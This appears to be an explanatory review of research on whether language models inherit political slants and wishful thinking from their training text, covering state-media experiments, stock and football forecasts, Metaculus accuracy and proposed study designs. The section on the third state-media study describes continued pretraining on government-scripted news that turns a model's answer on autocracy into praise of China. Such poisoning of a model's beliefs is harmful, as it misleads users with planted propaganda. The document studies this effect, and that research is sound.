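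Filters can change the mix of subjects more than the mix of countries. Lucy and colleagues applied a common set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, which removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion sites but only 19% from legal sites. Across regions of the world, the removal rate varied only from 26% to 31%.

Governments are easier to identify than most authors. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted web pages from state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied about 0.2% of the pages in Chinese and a similar share of recent pages in English, but 7.8% of those in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

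Among English pages from state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the final jump happened because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82% instead.

A group that is overrepresented in the training text slants a model only if its members lean the same way. American companies wrote much of the web, but they don't all hope for the same result in Saturday's match between clubs A and B. A government's outlets are more likely to agree with one another, so state media is a good place to look for an effect of training text.

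### Copies of the government's script

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, and only the third changed a model's training text. In the first, they looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They had traced about 530,000 newspaper articles to central government scripts, and they also had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched CulturaX for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

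About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24%. Human checkers thought that at least 86% of even the weakest matches involved copying.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, which helps explain why their match rate for Chinese was much lower, at 0.2%.

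Waight and colleagues also say that matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counts copied text for state media but only original pages for Wikipedia. When they made a fairer comparison by looking for copied text from both, state media had 12 times as many matches.

The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave each model the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training text therefore probably included the state's phrases. This doesn't show that the phrases affected the opinions in the models' answers, because a model can also memorise a slogan from an article that criticises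 it.

### Adding state media to a model

For the third study, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first group by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that overlapped with state media

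Every copy then received the same short post-training, almost all of it in English. The researchers asked 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 given only the post-training. If 50% of answers were judged more favourable, that would mean no change.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's new answer was more favourable than its original one almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the answer was yes from both the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text. The copy trained on the same amount of scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy but a democracy.

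The copies differed only in the text they were trained on, so that text must have caused the difference between their answers. The effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese, and weaker in English. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

The experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but it probably exaggerates how much they do in practice. The last text a model is trained on tends to influence it more, and these copies were trained on the state's articles at the end of pretraining. They were trained on nothing else at that point, whereas the matching documents made up less than 2% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training.

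In a further test, described in their supplement, the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese but otherwise kept the content the same, and the added news had a smaller effect. So even in the experiment that best supports the influence of training text, post-training helped determine how much that text affected the answers.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Nobody outside the companies can remove state media from a commercial model's training text and retrain the model. Waight and colleagues instead asked the models the same questions in two languages, assuming that an answer in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text.

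In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to 70 questions about China. One answer in each pair was originally in Chinese, but the team had translated each pair into the same language so the assistants couldn't tell which one. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

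With other models as judges and a larger set of questions, the share for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The fifth study found the same lean toward China on real users' questions about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party.

These comparisons are correlational, so they don't establish that state media causes the slant. Chinese text includes writing by many people who like their country independently of government influence, and censorship removes some of the writing by people who don't like theirs. Sycophancy toward users who write in Chinese could also contribute, and sycophancy could likewise have affected the results of Chupilkin's study of the war in Ukraine.

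The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Four models answered questions about a country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. Answers in the local language were more favourable, relative to the English ones, in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

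Countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark or Finland in many other ways, such as how much text their languages have online. To test whether models are just more polite in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern didn't appear there, so politeness alone doesn't explain it. The result mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison.

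The paper's models were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the memorisation, language and country comparisons on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports that the findings held. GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. The published list of replications doesn't include the training experiment, so the newer evidence is all correlational.

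### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent checked whether base models already have a slant. They tested the base and chat versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral from France, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China.

Each prompt described an invented incident between two real countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which models most consistently chose a different country for each question, as a real preference would require.

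They measured how much a model favoured China with

score = ln P(China) − ln P(other country),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to choosing that country as the more justified one. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. In English, the Chinese models scored as follows (the changes come from unrounded scores):

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat | Change |
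|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, therefore moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's location. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight. A test that also considers the size of the changes gives stronger evidence (*p* = 0.032).

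Qwen favoured China in nearly every type of dispute, and an instruction to be neutral reduced the lean by about half. Qwen also preferred the invented country "Zhaodong" to the equally invented "Bretherland", while Mistral preferred the reverse. Articles about these countries can't explain those preferences, because the countries don't exist. But when the researchers let the models explain their reasoning before answering, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, and it picked China only slightly more often than the other country.

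The language of the prompt affected the results, but not in the same direction for every model. Five of the seven chat models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, while Qwen and Baichuan favoured it less. Mistral scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 in French, but it rarely gave a usable answer in English. Its chat version put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, and its base version put 0.04%.

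### Did the base models have no preference?

A base model could also score near zero because it didn't understand the task. If it ignores the story and gives answer A a 70% chance every time, it will appear perfectly neutral once the researchers average over both orders of the countries. Post-training teaches models to follow questions of this kind, so it could reveal a lean that was already there. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although they think Qwen's large change suggests a new preference.

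Some base models do show preferences in other tests. The base version of Llama-3-70B already chose Biden in 85 of 100 votes. OptimismBench's paired base and chat models showed how much post-training can change a model's answers, regardless of what it believes.

The choice of scenarios also makes an effect of state media less likely to appear. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen because they wanted disputes in which the two countries could swap roles. Waight and colleagues found state text concentrated around leaders and institutions. A model could have learned the government's account of the Communist Party without learning to excuse China for shooting down an aircraft in a hypothetical dispute.

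### Why both results can be right

The two teams made different comparisons. Let *t* be a model's lean in a particular language after pretraining, and let *r* be the change that post-training makes in that language. If the two simply add up, the finished chat model leans by *t* + *r*. Bladon and Bent subtract the base model's score from the chat model's, which leaves

(*t* + *r*) − *t* = *r*.

Their comparison removes everything the base model learned from its text. Waight and colleagues' audits compare two languages in the same finished model, which leaves

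(*t* in Chinese − *t* in English) + (*r* in Chinese − *r* in English).

This comparison cannot detect an effect of post-training that is the same in both languages. Suppose a base model scores 0 on China in English and +0.5 in Chinese, and post-training lowers both scores by 1. The chat model will then score −1 in English and −0.5 in Chinese. Bladon and Bent would correctly find a large shift from post-training, and Waight and colleagues would correctly find that the training text made the Chinese answers more favourable.

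There is a hint of such an effect in Bladon and Bent's figures. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Excluding Mistral, which hardly answered, and GLM, whose base version may already have had some post-training, the average difference is 0.17, enough to turn an even choice into about 54% for China. This is small compared with Qwen's change of 3.06, but it was there before post-training. The translation may have contributed, because the researchers had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

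But post-training doesn't always affect two languages equally. Mistral's chat version shifted toward China by 2.64 when the prompt was in Chinese, compared with 0.60 for its base version. So post-training could explain some of the difference that Waight and colleagues found in commercial models. But across all seven of Bladon and Bent's models, the chat versions shifted by an average of only 0.20 more than the base versions, which could easily be chance.

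Chinese training text alone also doesn't explain some cases well. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more biased about Taiwan in English than in Chinese. Qwen likewise favoured China more in English (+2.91) than in Chinese (+1.92). If Chinese text were the main source, the lean should have been stronger in Chinese. The Taiwan study suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have deliberately promoted the Chinese government's position to foreigners, but calls this speculative.

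Chinese developers also have legal reasons to adjust their models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that China's rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's location influences the choice of training text, the languages and the moderation all at once. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, and any of these factors could have been responsible.

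On current evidence, training text can give a model a slant, especially in the language of that text, and post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. For the seven small models that Bladon and Bent tested, post-training explains more of the final position on disputes between countries than the training text does. Their title is too strong as a general claim, because their test can't detect everything a base model has learned.

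### Approval is not expectation

Neither team measured whether a favourable tone leads a model to give favoured outcomes higher chances in its forecasts. Waight and colleagues asked whether Xi was a good leader and whether Chinese local elections were fair. Bladon and Bent asked who was in the right. A model could answer all these questions more favourably and still give China's economy the same chance of meeting next year's growth target.

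A model trained on articles that praise a government and predict it will meet a target might become more optimistic about that target. But governments also publish warnings, and training on many articles about foreign threats could lead a model to overestimate the chance of war.

Even a higher forecast for China's economy might reflect the account officials favour rather than what writers hoped for. Sports fans are a better source of real hopes, but their writing is less coordinated. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most if it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Supporters of Iceland's national team, who write in Icelandic, come closer to meeting these conditions than supporters of an English football club, who meet few of them because rival fans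 answer in the same language.

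## Forecasts checked against results: stocks, the World Cup and Metaculus

Researchers have to compare many of a model's forecasts with results to find a bias. If a model gives club A a 54% chance and A wins, the forecast could still have been too high. To calculate the signed error, researchers average the forecast probabilities and subtract the share of the events that happened.

As with elections, a small lean takes many results to detect. By the same standard, a four-point lean in truly 50:50 matches would take 625 matches to detect. The model also must not already know the results, which rules out most questions about past events unless researchers disguise them.

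### Stock forecasts that are too high

Stock returns suit this kind of test because there are many results and people mostly hope for the same outcome. Most investors gain when shares rise, and comparatively few bet on a fall, whereas fans of rival clubs want opposite outcomes.

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues tested GPT-4o as follows:

1. They randomly chose 50 months between 1926 and 2023, and ten stocks for each month, ranging from very small companies to very large ones.
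2. For each stock, they gave the model five to ten years of monthly returns. The prompt called the stock "a financial asset" and left out its name and the dates, so the model could not simply recall what happened next.
3. The model stated the return it expected for the next month. It also gave a low figure and a high figure, each of which the actual return should have a one-in-ten chance of falling outside.

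GPT-4o forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%. The past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38%, and the stocks went on to return 1.12%. Compounded over a year, 2.0% a month comes to about 27%, and 1.12% to about 14%. Monthly returns vary so much that the gap between forecasts and results could be chance in a sample of this size (*p* = 0.11), but it was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. The gap between the forecasts and the past returns was statistically significant and large enough to matter to an investor.

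GPT-4o's forecasts were too high partly because fewer than 1% of them were for a loss. But its median and highest forecasts were also too high. The model overestimated most for stocks with poor past returns, as would happen if it mixed the past average with some high default number.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the average monthly stock return over the next ten years, and its answers averaged 4.11%. At that rate, $1 would grow to about $125 in ten years. Wishful thinking seems a poor explanation for a number so far out of line. The model may just be bad at judging what a normal monthly return is.

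### Too few large gains

The high and low figures don't look like wishful thinking either. In Mayraz's formula for wishful belief, desire moves a bell curve upward without changing its width. A forecaster biased in this way would set the high figure too high, so fewer than 10% of returns would exceed it. But 19.3% of returns exceeded GPT-4o's high figure, while 11.4% fell below its low figure. The model overestimated the average return but underestimated the chance of a very large gain, which is presumably the outcome a hopeful investor wants most.

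The ranges were also too narrow, containing 69% of the actual returns instead of 80%. Ranges taken directly from each stock's past returns would have contained 78%. Companies' finance chiefs did much worse in an earlier survey that Chen and colleagues cite, giving ranges that contained the stock market's actual return only 36% of the time.

GPT-4o was also more optimistic when it saw a stock's history as a chart of returns than as a chart of prices. Someone who owned the stock would want the same thing in both cases, so desire can't explain the difference. In contrast, people in an earlier experiment had lower expectations after seeing return charts than after seeing price charts. Asking for a future return instead of a future price affected people's forecasts but made little difference to GPT-4o's.

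### Following a trend is different from hoping

Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o extrapolates, ranking stocks as if their recent returns will continue. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they would do in the coming week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from 12 weeks of returns, again without names. The latest week influenced its rankings more than ten times as much as the week before, compared with about three times for the human participants. Real returns tended to reverse slightly, so the stocks GPT-4o ranked higher did worse on average.

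Extrapolation leads to gloomy forecasts after a stock falls, when a hopeful owner would expect a recovery. Rankings also can't reveal optimism about stocks overall, because the average rank of ten stocks is always 5.5.

However, extrapolation can produce optimism if a model gives more weight to gains than to losses. Suppose it adds 20% of last month's gain to its forecast but subtracts only 10% of last month's loss. It then adds two points after a 10% rise and subtracts one after a 10% fall, so its forecasts are half a point too high on average. GPT-4o's rankings responded more strongly to recent gains than to recent losses, whereas people responded more strongly to losses. If its monthly forecasts did the same, that could explain much of their excess over past returns.

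The researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flow and got almost the same rankings, so the habit evidently isn't specific to share prices. But investors also want cash flow to rise, and a label such as "layoffs" would have been a better test of whether desire explains the habit.

### Training the habit out

Telling GPT-4o to avoid human biases had little effect on its forecasts for the whole stock market. A prompt that summarised the research on extrapolation reduced the weight on the latest month by only about a third. According to Princeton BCF's *T. Clifton Green on ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by one of the researchers, models show these biases even though they "know" the concepts.

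Further training worked better. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B on examples that paired a year of a stock's monthly returns with the return that followed. Their method keeps the model's original numbers fixed and trains a small added set, usually less than 1% of the total. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars. The training examples came from 2001 to 2011, and the test covered 2016 to 2024.

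Before this training, an extra ten points of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast by 3.9 points. Afterwards, the same increase lowered the forecast by 1.2 points, in line with the tendency of real returns to reverse. In a separate experiment with artificial number series, training on the mathematically correct forecasts removed most of the model's overreaction to new numbers.

These figures measure how forecasts respond to past returns, not whether the forecasts are too high on average. A model that added one point to every forecast would produce the same figures. Training on actual returns should also reduce any such overestimate, but the response to the latest month's return can't show whether it did.

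Gao and colleagues think the habit comes from financial journalism and investment forums in the pretraining text, and that human raters may have reinforced it in post-training. Their experiment doesn't test this, because training on correct answers could remove a habit whatever its source, and they started with a chat model that had already been through both stages.

Larger models may need less correction. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put questions from psychology experiments to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer every time. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so five times and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro twice. On six questions about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble or a sure payment, larger and newer models tended instead to answer less rationally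 and more like people. Claude 3 Opus answered four as most people do, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three and the older Claude 2 one.

In wishful thinking a preference distorts a belief, so it isn't obvious which trend it should follow. Larger models generally predict text better, so if models simply copied the errors in their training text, larger ones should have copied more of the errors about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the statistical truth in their training data. But greater size doesn't reliably prevent these errors. In Chen and colleagues' stock-market test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than the Gemini models Bini and colleagues tested, extrapolated much as GPT-4o did.

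### Four models and a bookmaker at the World Cup

Football forecasts involve rival loyalties, which stock forecasts lack. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches. About a day before each match, the models searched the web and estimated each team's chance of winning and the chance of a draw. The researchers compared these estimates with the chances implied by a bookmaker's odds, after removing the bookmaker's margin.

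| Forecaster | Most likely result was correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | 68.3% | 0.4688 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.4706 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.4729 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 |

This version of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all three outcomes, so the scores look worse than those for yes-or-no questions. A forecast that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance always scores 0.667.

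All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of the matches. The chances they gave the first-named team closely followed the bookmaker's, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The bookmaker had the best score overall, but three of the models did slightly better in the 32 knockout matches. With so few matches, these small differences are weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Copying betting odds probably explains part of the agreement. Claude mentioned odds in every forecast and GPT-5.5 in 92% of them. Gemini mentioned them in only 12%, yet its forecasts were close to the bookmaker's, either because it used odds without mentioning them or because it read the same team news. Gemini was the one that differed in six of the eight matches where the models disagreed.

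Ding and colleagues did not test whether the models leaned toward popular teams or teams from English-speaking countries. A high correlation with the odds doesn't rule this out, since a model could add four percentage points to England's chances in every match and still follow the odds closely. All four models wrongly backed the United States against Belgium, which won 4–1, but the United States was the favourite. The models made the same mistake when they backed Brazil against Norway, so the error wasn't limited to English-speaking favourites.

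The researchers released the forecasts and odds, so a better check is possible. For each match involving England, for example, someone could subtract the bookmaker's chance of an England win from the model's and average the differences. Lucky goals would not affect this comparison. It also avoids the problem with OptimismBench, because each forecast divides 100% among the possible results, so a model can't raise all of them at once. But the odds may reflect some bettors' hopes, and a model that copied them would inherit wishful thinking through its web search instead of its training text.

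### Different models, similar errors

If models learned the same hopes from the same text, their errors should be alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for similar errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The models received each question with its background but had no access to the web. The questions closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have known some of the answers. Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence.

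The signed errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after he removed those questions. He concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise. Together they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the usual formula for correlated errors.

The correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common, because both errors in each pair subtract the same result. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and write down random chances that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. They never communicate, and half of the events happen. Their errors will still have a correlation of

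0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15²) = 0.92,

where 0.25 is the variance of the results. Both forecasters are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but this is fair only if those come from similar yes-or-no questions. Comparing how the models depart from a good forecast, such as the Metaculus community's, would be a better measure of shared bias.

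All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12 points (GPT-4o), 7 points (Claude) and 14 points (Gemini). Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, about twice the community's 0.084.

A model can lean toward "yes" without leaning toward good news. Many forecasting questions ask whether something will change by a certain date, so a model that tends to say yes, or that expects too much change, will overestimate the chance of a war as well as the chance of a cure. To counter this, Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo.

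### Did the models learn people's errors?

Spiro's most direct evidence on inheritance comes from sorting the questions by topic. He compared the models' average errors with the community's errors on questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when few people could have consulted such a model. The table gives signed errors in percentage points:

| Topic | Models | Community before the launch | Number of earlier questions |
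|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | 20 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | 90 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | 34 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | 31 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | 16 |

The two sets of errors correlated at 0.87, and Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The match for technology is striking, and enthusiasm for new technology could naturally lead to wishful thinking.

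But the correlation covers only five topics and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). People and models were also scored against the same results, so if unusually few of the 16 technology questions came out "yes", both would appear too hopeful about technology. For 16 independent 50:50 questions, chance alone typically shifts the average result by about 12 points. On later questions, the community underestimated technology by 8 points and the correlation across topics was −0.28, though these figures come from even fewer questions.

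A question's topic also doesn't show which answer people wanted. A health question might ask about a vaccine or an epidemic, and overestimating the chance of "yes" would be hopeful for the vaccine but fearful for the epidemic. Spiro's data could help test for wishful thinking if someone sorted the questions by whether most writers would have welcomed a "yes".

### Little sign of spread to human forecasters

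If people consult models, the models' errors could spread back to people and into the text that trains later models. Spiro checked for this with 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. He compared the community's forecasts from before November 2022 with those from February 2023 onward to see whether they had moved toward the forecasts the three models would give.

The community's forecasts had moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20 (*p* = 0.007). But people and models may both get closer to the truth as evidence builds up. Once Spiro accounted for the community's movement toward the actual result, a ten-point gap between the community and the models predicted a shift of only 0.23 points toward the models, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.36).

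Spiro's test was too weak to rule out a small effect, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size he observed. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people who use chatbots. And Spiro collected the models' answers in 2025, but a forecaster in February 2023 could have consulted only much earlier models, whose errors may have been different.

### How good model forecasters are now

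The models in Spiro's study are old and could not search for news. The best current systems can search for news, and they forecast about as well as expert humans.

The newest comparison is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), an analysis of a Metaculus tournament published on December 1. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, a difference easily explained by chance (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the latest tournament, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual AI system.

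ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), gives similar evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same limitation. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem, because people and AI systems answered the same questions.

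ForecastBench shows its entrants the current price on questions taken from prediction markets, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether they improved on it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably did better. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than market prices on 1,610 questions, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone.

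These results mostly come from specialised systems that search repeatedly and combine many forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

### How large a lean could accuracy hide?

High accuracy only loosely limits how wishful a model can be. If a model's forecasts are perfect except that it adds *d* to the chance of every wanted outcome, its Brier score on yes-or-no questions gets worse by *d*², which is why the four-point lean toward club A barely changes the score. In the World Cup version of the score, moving *d* of probability from one team to the other would worsen the score by 2*d*². A four-point shift would worsen it by 0.0032, which is less than the gap between GPT-5.5 and the bookmaker.

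Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 behind the superforecasters. A lean of 13 points on every question would have been enough to cause the whole gap, as would a lean of 41 points on one question in ten. The gap has since shrunk, so a lean of 13 points across all topics now looks unlikely in the best systems. They could still lean by a few points, and by much more on the few questions where one group wrote most of the text.

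Some methods that improve accuracy would leave a wishful bias in place or even increase it. Averaging several models cancels their separate errors but not a bias they all share. Alur and colleagues found that models stay too close to 50%, so they move forecasts toward 0 or 100%. Squaring the odds, for instance, would turn a 54% forecast for club A into 58%.

A model without web access has much more room for error. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no search results or other information. On events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, the share that came out "yes", would have scored about 0.216. These models had to rely on what they learned in training, so any effect of writers' hopes on forecasts should be easier to find here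 than in systems that read the latest news and odds.

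## How to test for inherited wishful thinking, and how to forecast meanwhile

A model without web access is the best subject for a direct test, because its forecasts can come only from its training and the prompt. The studies of forecasts so far have not measured what the writers of the training text wanted. Spiro, for example, sorted his Metaculus questions by topic but not by which answer people hoped for, which a survey could measure.

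### Measuring what the writers wanted

The study could have five steps:

1. Choose yes-or-no questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Most writers should want a "yes" to about half of them and a "no" to the rest.
2. While the questions are still open, ask people from several groups how much they want a "yes", from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), and how likely they think it is. The groups could be supporters of different clubs, or voters from different parties and countries.
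3. Multiply each group's average rating by its share of the text on that subject, and add up the results.
4. Ask the base model and the chat model for the chance of a "yes", in neutral words.
5. When the results are in, calculate the signed errors and fit this equation:

signed error = *a* + *b* × desire + *c* × expectation + chance.

Here *a* is the model's lean toward "yes" regardless of what anyone wants, *b* is its lean toward what people want, and *c* is its lean toward what people expected.

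In the match between clubs A and B, A's fans wrote 70% of the text and rate an A win at +1. B's fans wrote the other 30% and rate it at −1, so the weighted desire is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the model leans four points toward A, *b* is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points per unit of desire, which is how far each fan leaned in the original example.

The third step is the hardest because most web pages don't identify their authors' loyalties. A model with public training text, such as OLMo-2, would help, but researchers would still have to try several plausible estimates of how much of the text each group wrote and see whether the answer changes.

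The equation includes expectation because people may have good reasons to expect the result they want. If their evidence was misleading and the model learned from it too, the model's errors would lean toward what they wanted without any wishful thinking.

But the writers' own expectations can't be the only control, because hope has already raised them. In the football example, the fans' weighted expectation is 54%. For any 50:50 match, it equals 50 plus ten times the weighted desire, so the regression can't separate the effect of expectation from the effect of desire. The survey should also include people who follow the subject closely but don't care who wins, and use their expectations as the main control.

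If *b* is positive at first but disappears once the writers' expectations are added, the model has probably copied their hopeful forecasts. If *b* stays positive, the model leans further towards the hoped-for outcome than the writers did. It may have treated wishes as forecasts, as Swamy and colleagues' classifier did with the tennis fan who wanted Nadal to win.

### How many questions it takes

If the model gives A a 54% chance, its error will be either −46 or +54 points. Across questions like this, errors have a standard deviation of about 48 points when the forecasts contain some information. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires the effect to be 2.8 times its standard error. For a four-point lean, the number of independent questions is

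(2.8 × 48 / 4)² ≈ 1,130.

A study of 625 matches, the figure given earlier, would miss a four-point lean about half the time, because that lean is twice its standard error.

Asking the same question in two languages or two wordings and comparing the answers takes much less data, because the unknown true chance cancels out. If the differences vary by about 10 points from question to question, 49 pairs are enough.

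| Size of the lean or difference | Questions needed when checking against results | Pairs needed when comparing two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,130 | 49 |
| 2 points | 4,520 | 196 |
| 1 point | 18,100 | 785 |

The paired design can't show which answer is wrong. If a model gives A a 56% chance in Spanish and 52% in English, the Spanish answer may be too high, the English one may be too low, or both may be wrong.

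The figures in the first column also depend on A's fans having written 70% of the text. If they wrote only 55%, the expected lean falls from four points to one, and the study needs 16 times as many questions. Researchers should therefore choose subjects on which one side wrote far more than the other.

Comparing forecasts with prediction-market prices would also reduce the noise, but prices can also be too high for outcomes people hope for. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a play-money betting site, in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The answer was "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. A model that matched the prices in the personal markets would appear unbiased when compared with them,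 but its forecasts would be 4.4 points too high on average.

The excess appeared within a day of trading, even when the person the market was about never traded. It did not appear in markets about outcomes that person would not want, such as falling ill. The other traders could have been thinking wishfully on the person's behalf, but they also knew little beyond the stated goal, and someone who sees only a plan may overestimate its chance of success without caring whether it succeeds.

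### Training one model on rival supporters

Even a clear result from the survey would be a correlation. Clubs with many fans are also famous, and a model might overrate famous clubs for some other reason. A causal test has to change the text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media:

1. Collect posts that rival supporters wrote before the same matches. Replace the clubs' names with invented ones, so that the model can't use what it already knows about them.
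2. Make several copies of one base model and continue the pretraining of each. In one copy, A's supporters write 70% of the posts. In another they write 30%, and in a third half.
3. Give every copy the same match reports, league tables and team news. Keep the number of times each club appears the same too, since mentioning an option can raise its probability.
4. Ask every copy for the chances in later matches.
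5. Give all the copies identical post-training and ask again.

If fans lean by 10 points and the model fully reproduces their lean, the first copy should lean 4 points toward A, the second 4 points toward B, and the third not at all. A lean toward A in all three copies would have to come from the shared facts or the original model. If the copies differ before post-training and agree after it, post-training has removed or hidden the lean learned from the posts.

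Training two more copies of the model could show what it picks up. One would learn from posts that say who will win, and the other from posts by the same people that say who is more likely to win. People's hopes affect the first kind of sentence more, so the first copy should lean further toward the side those people want to win.

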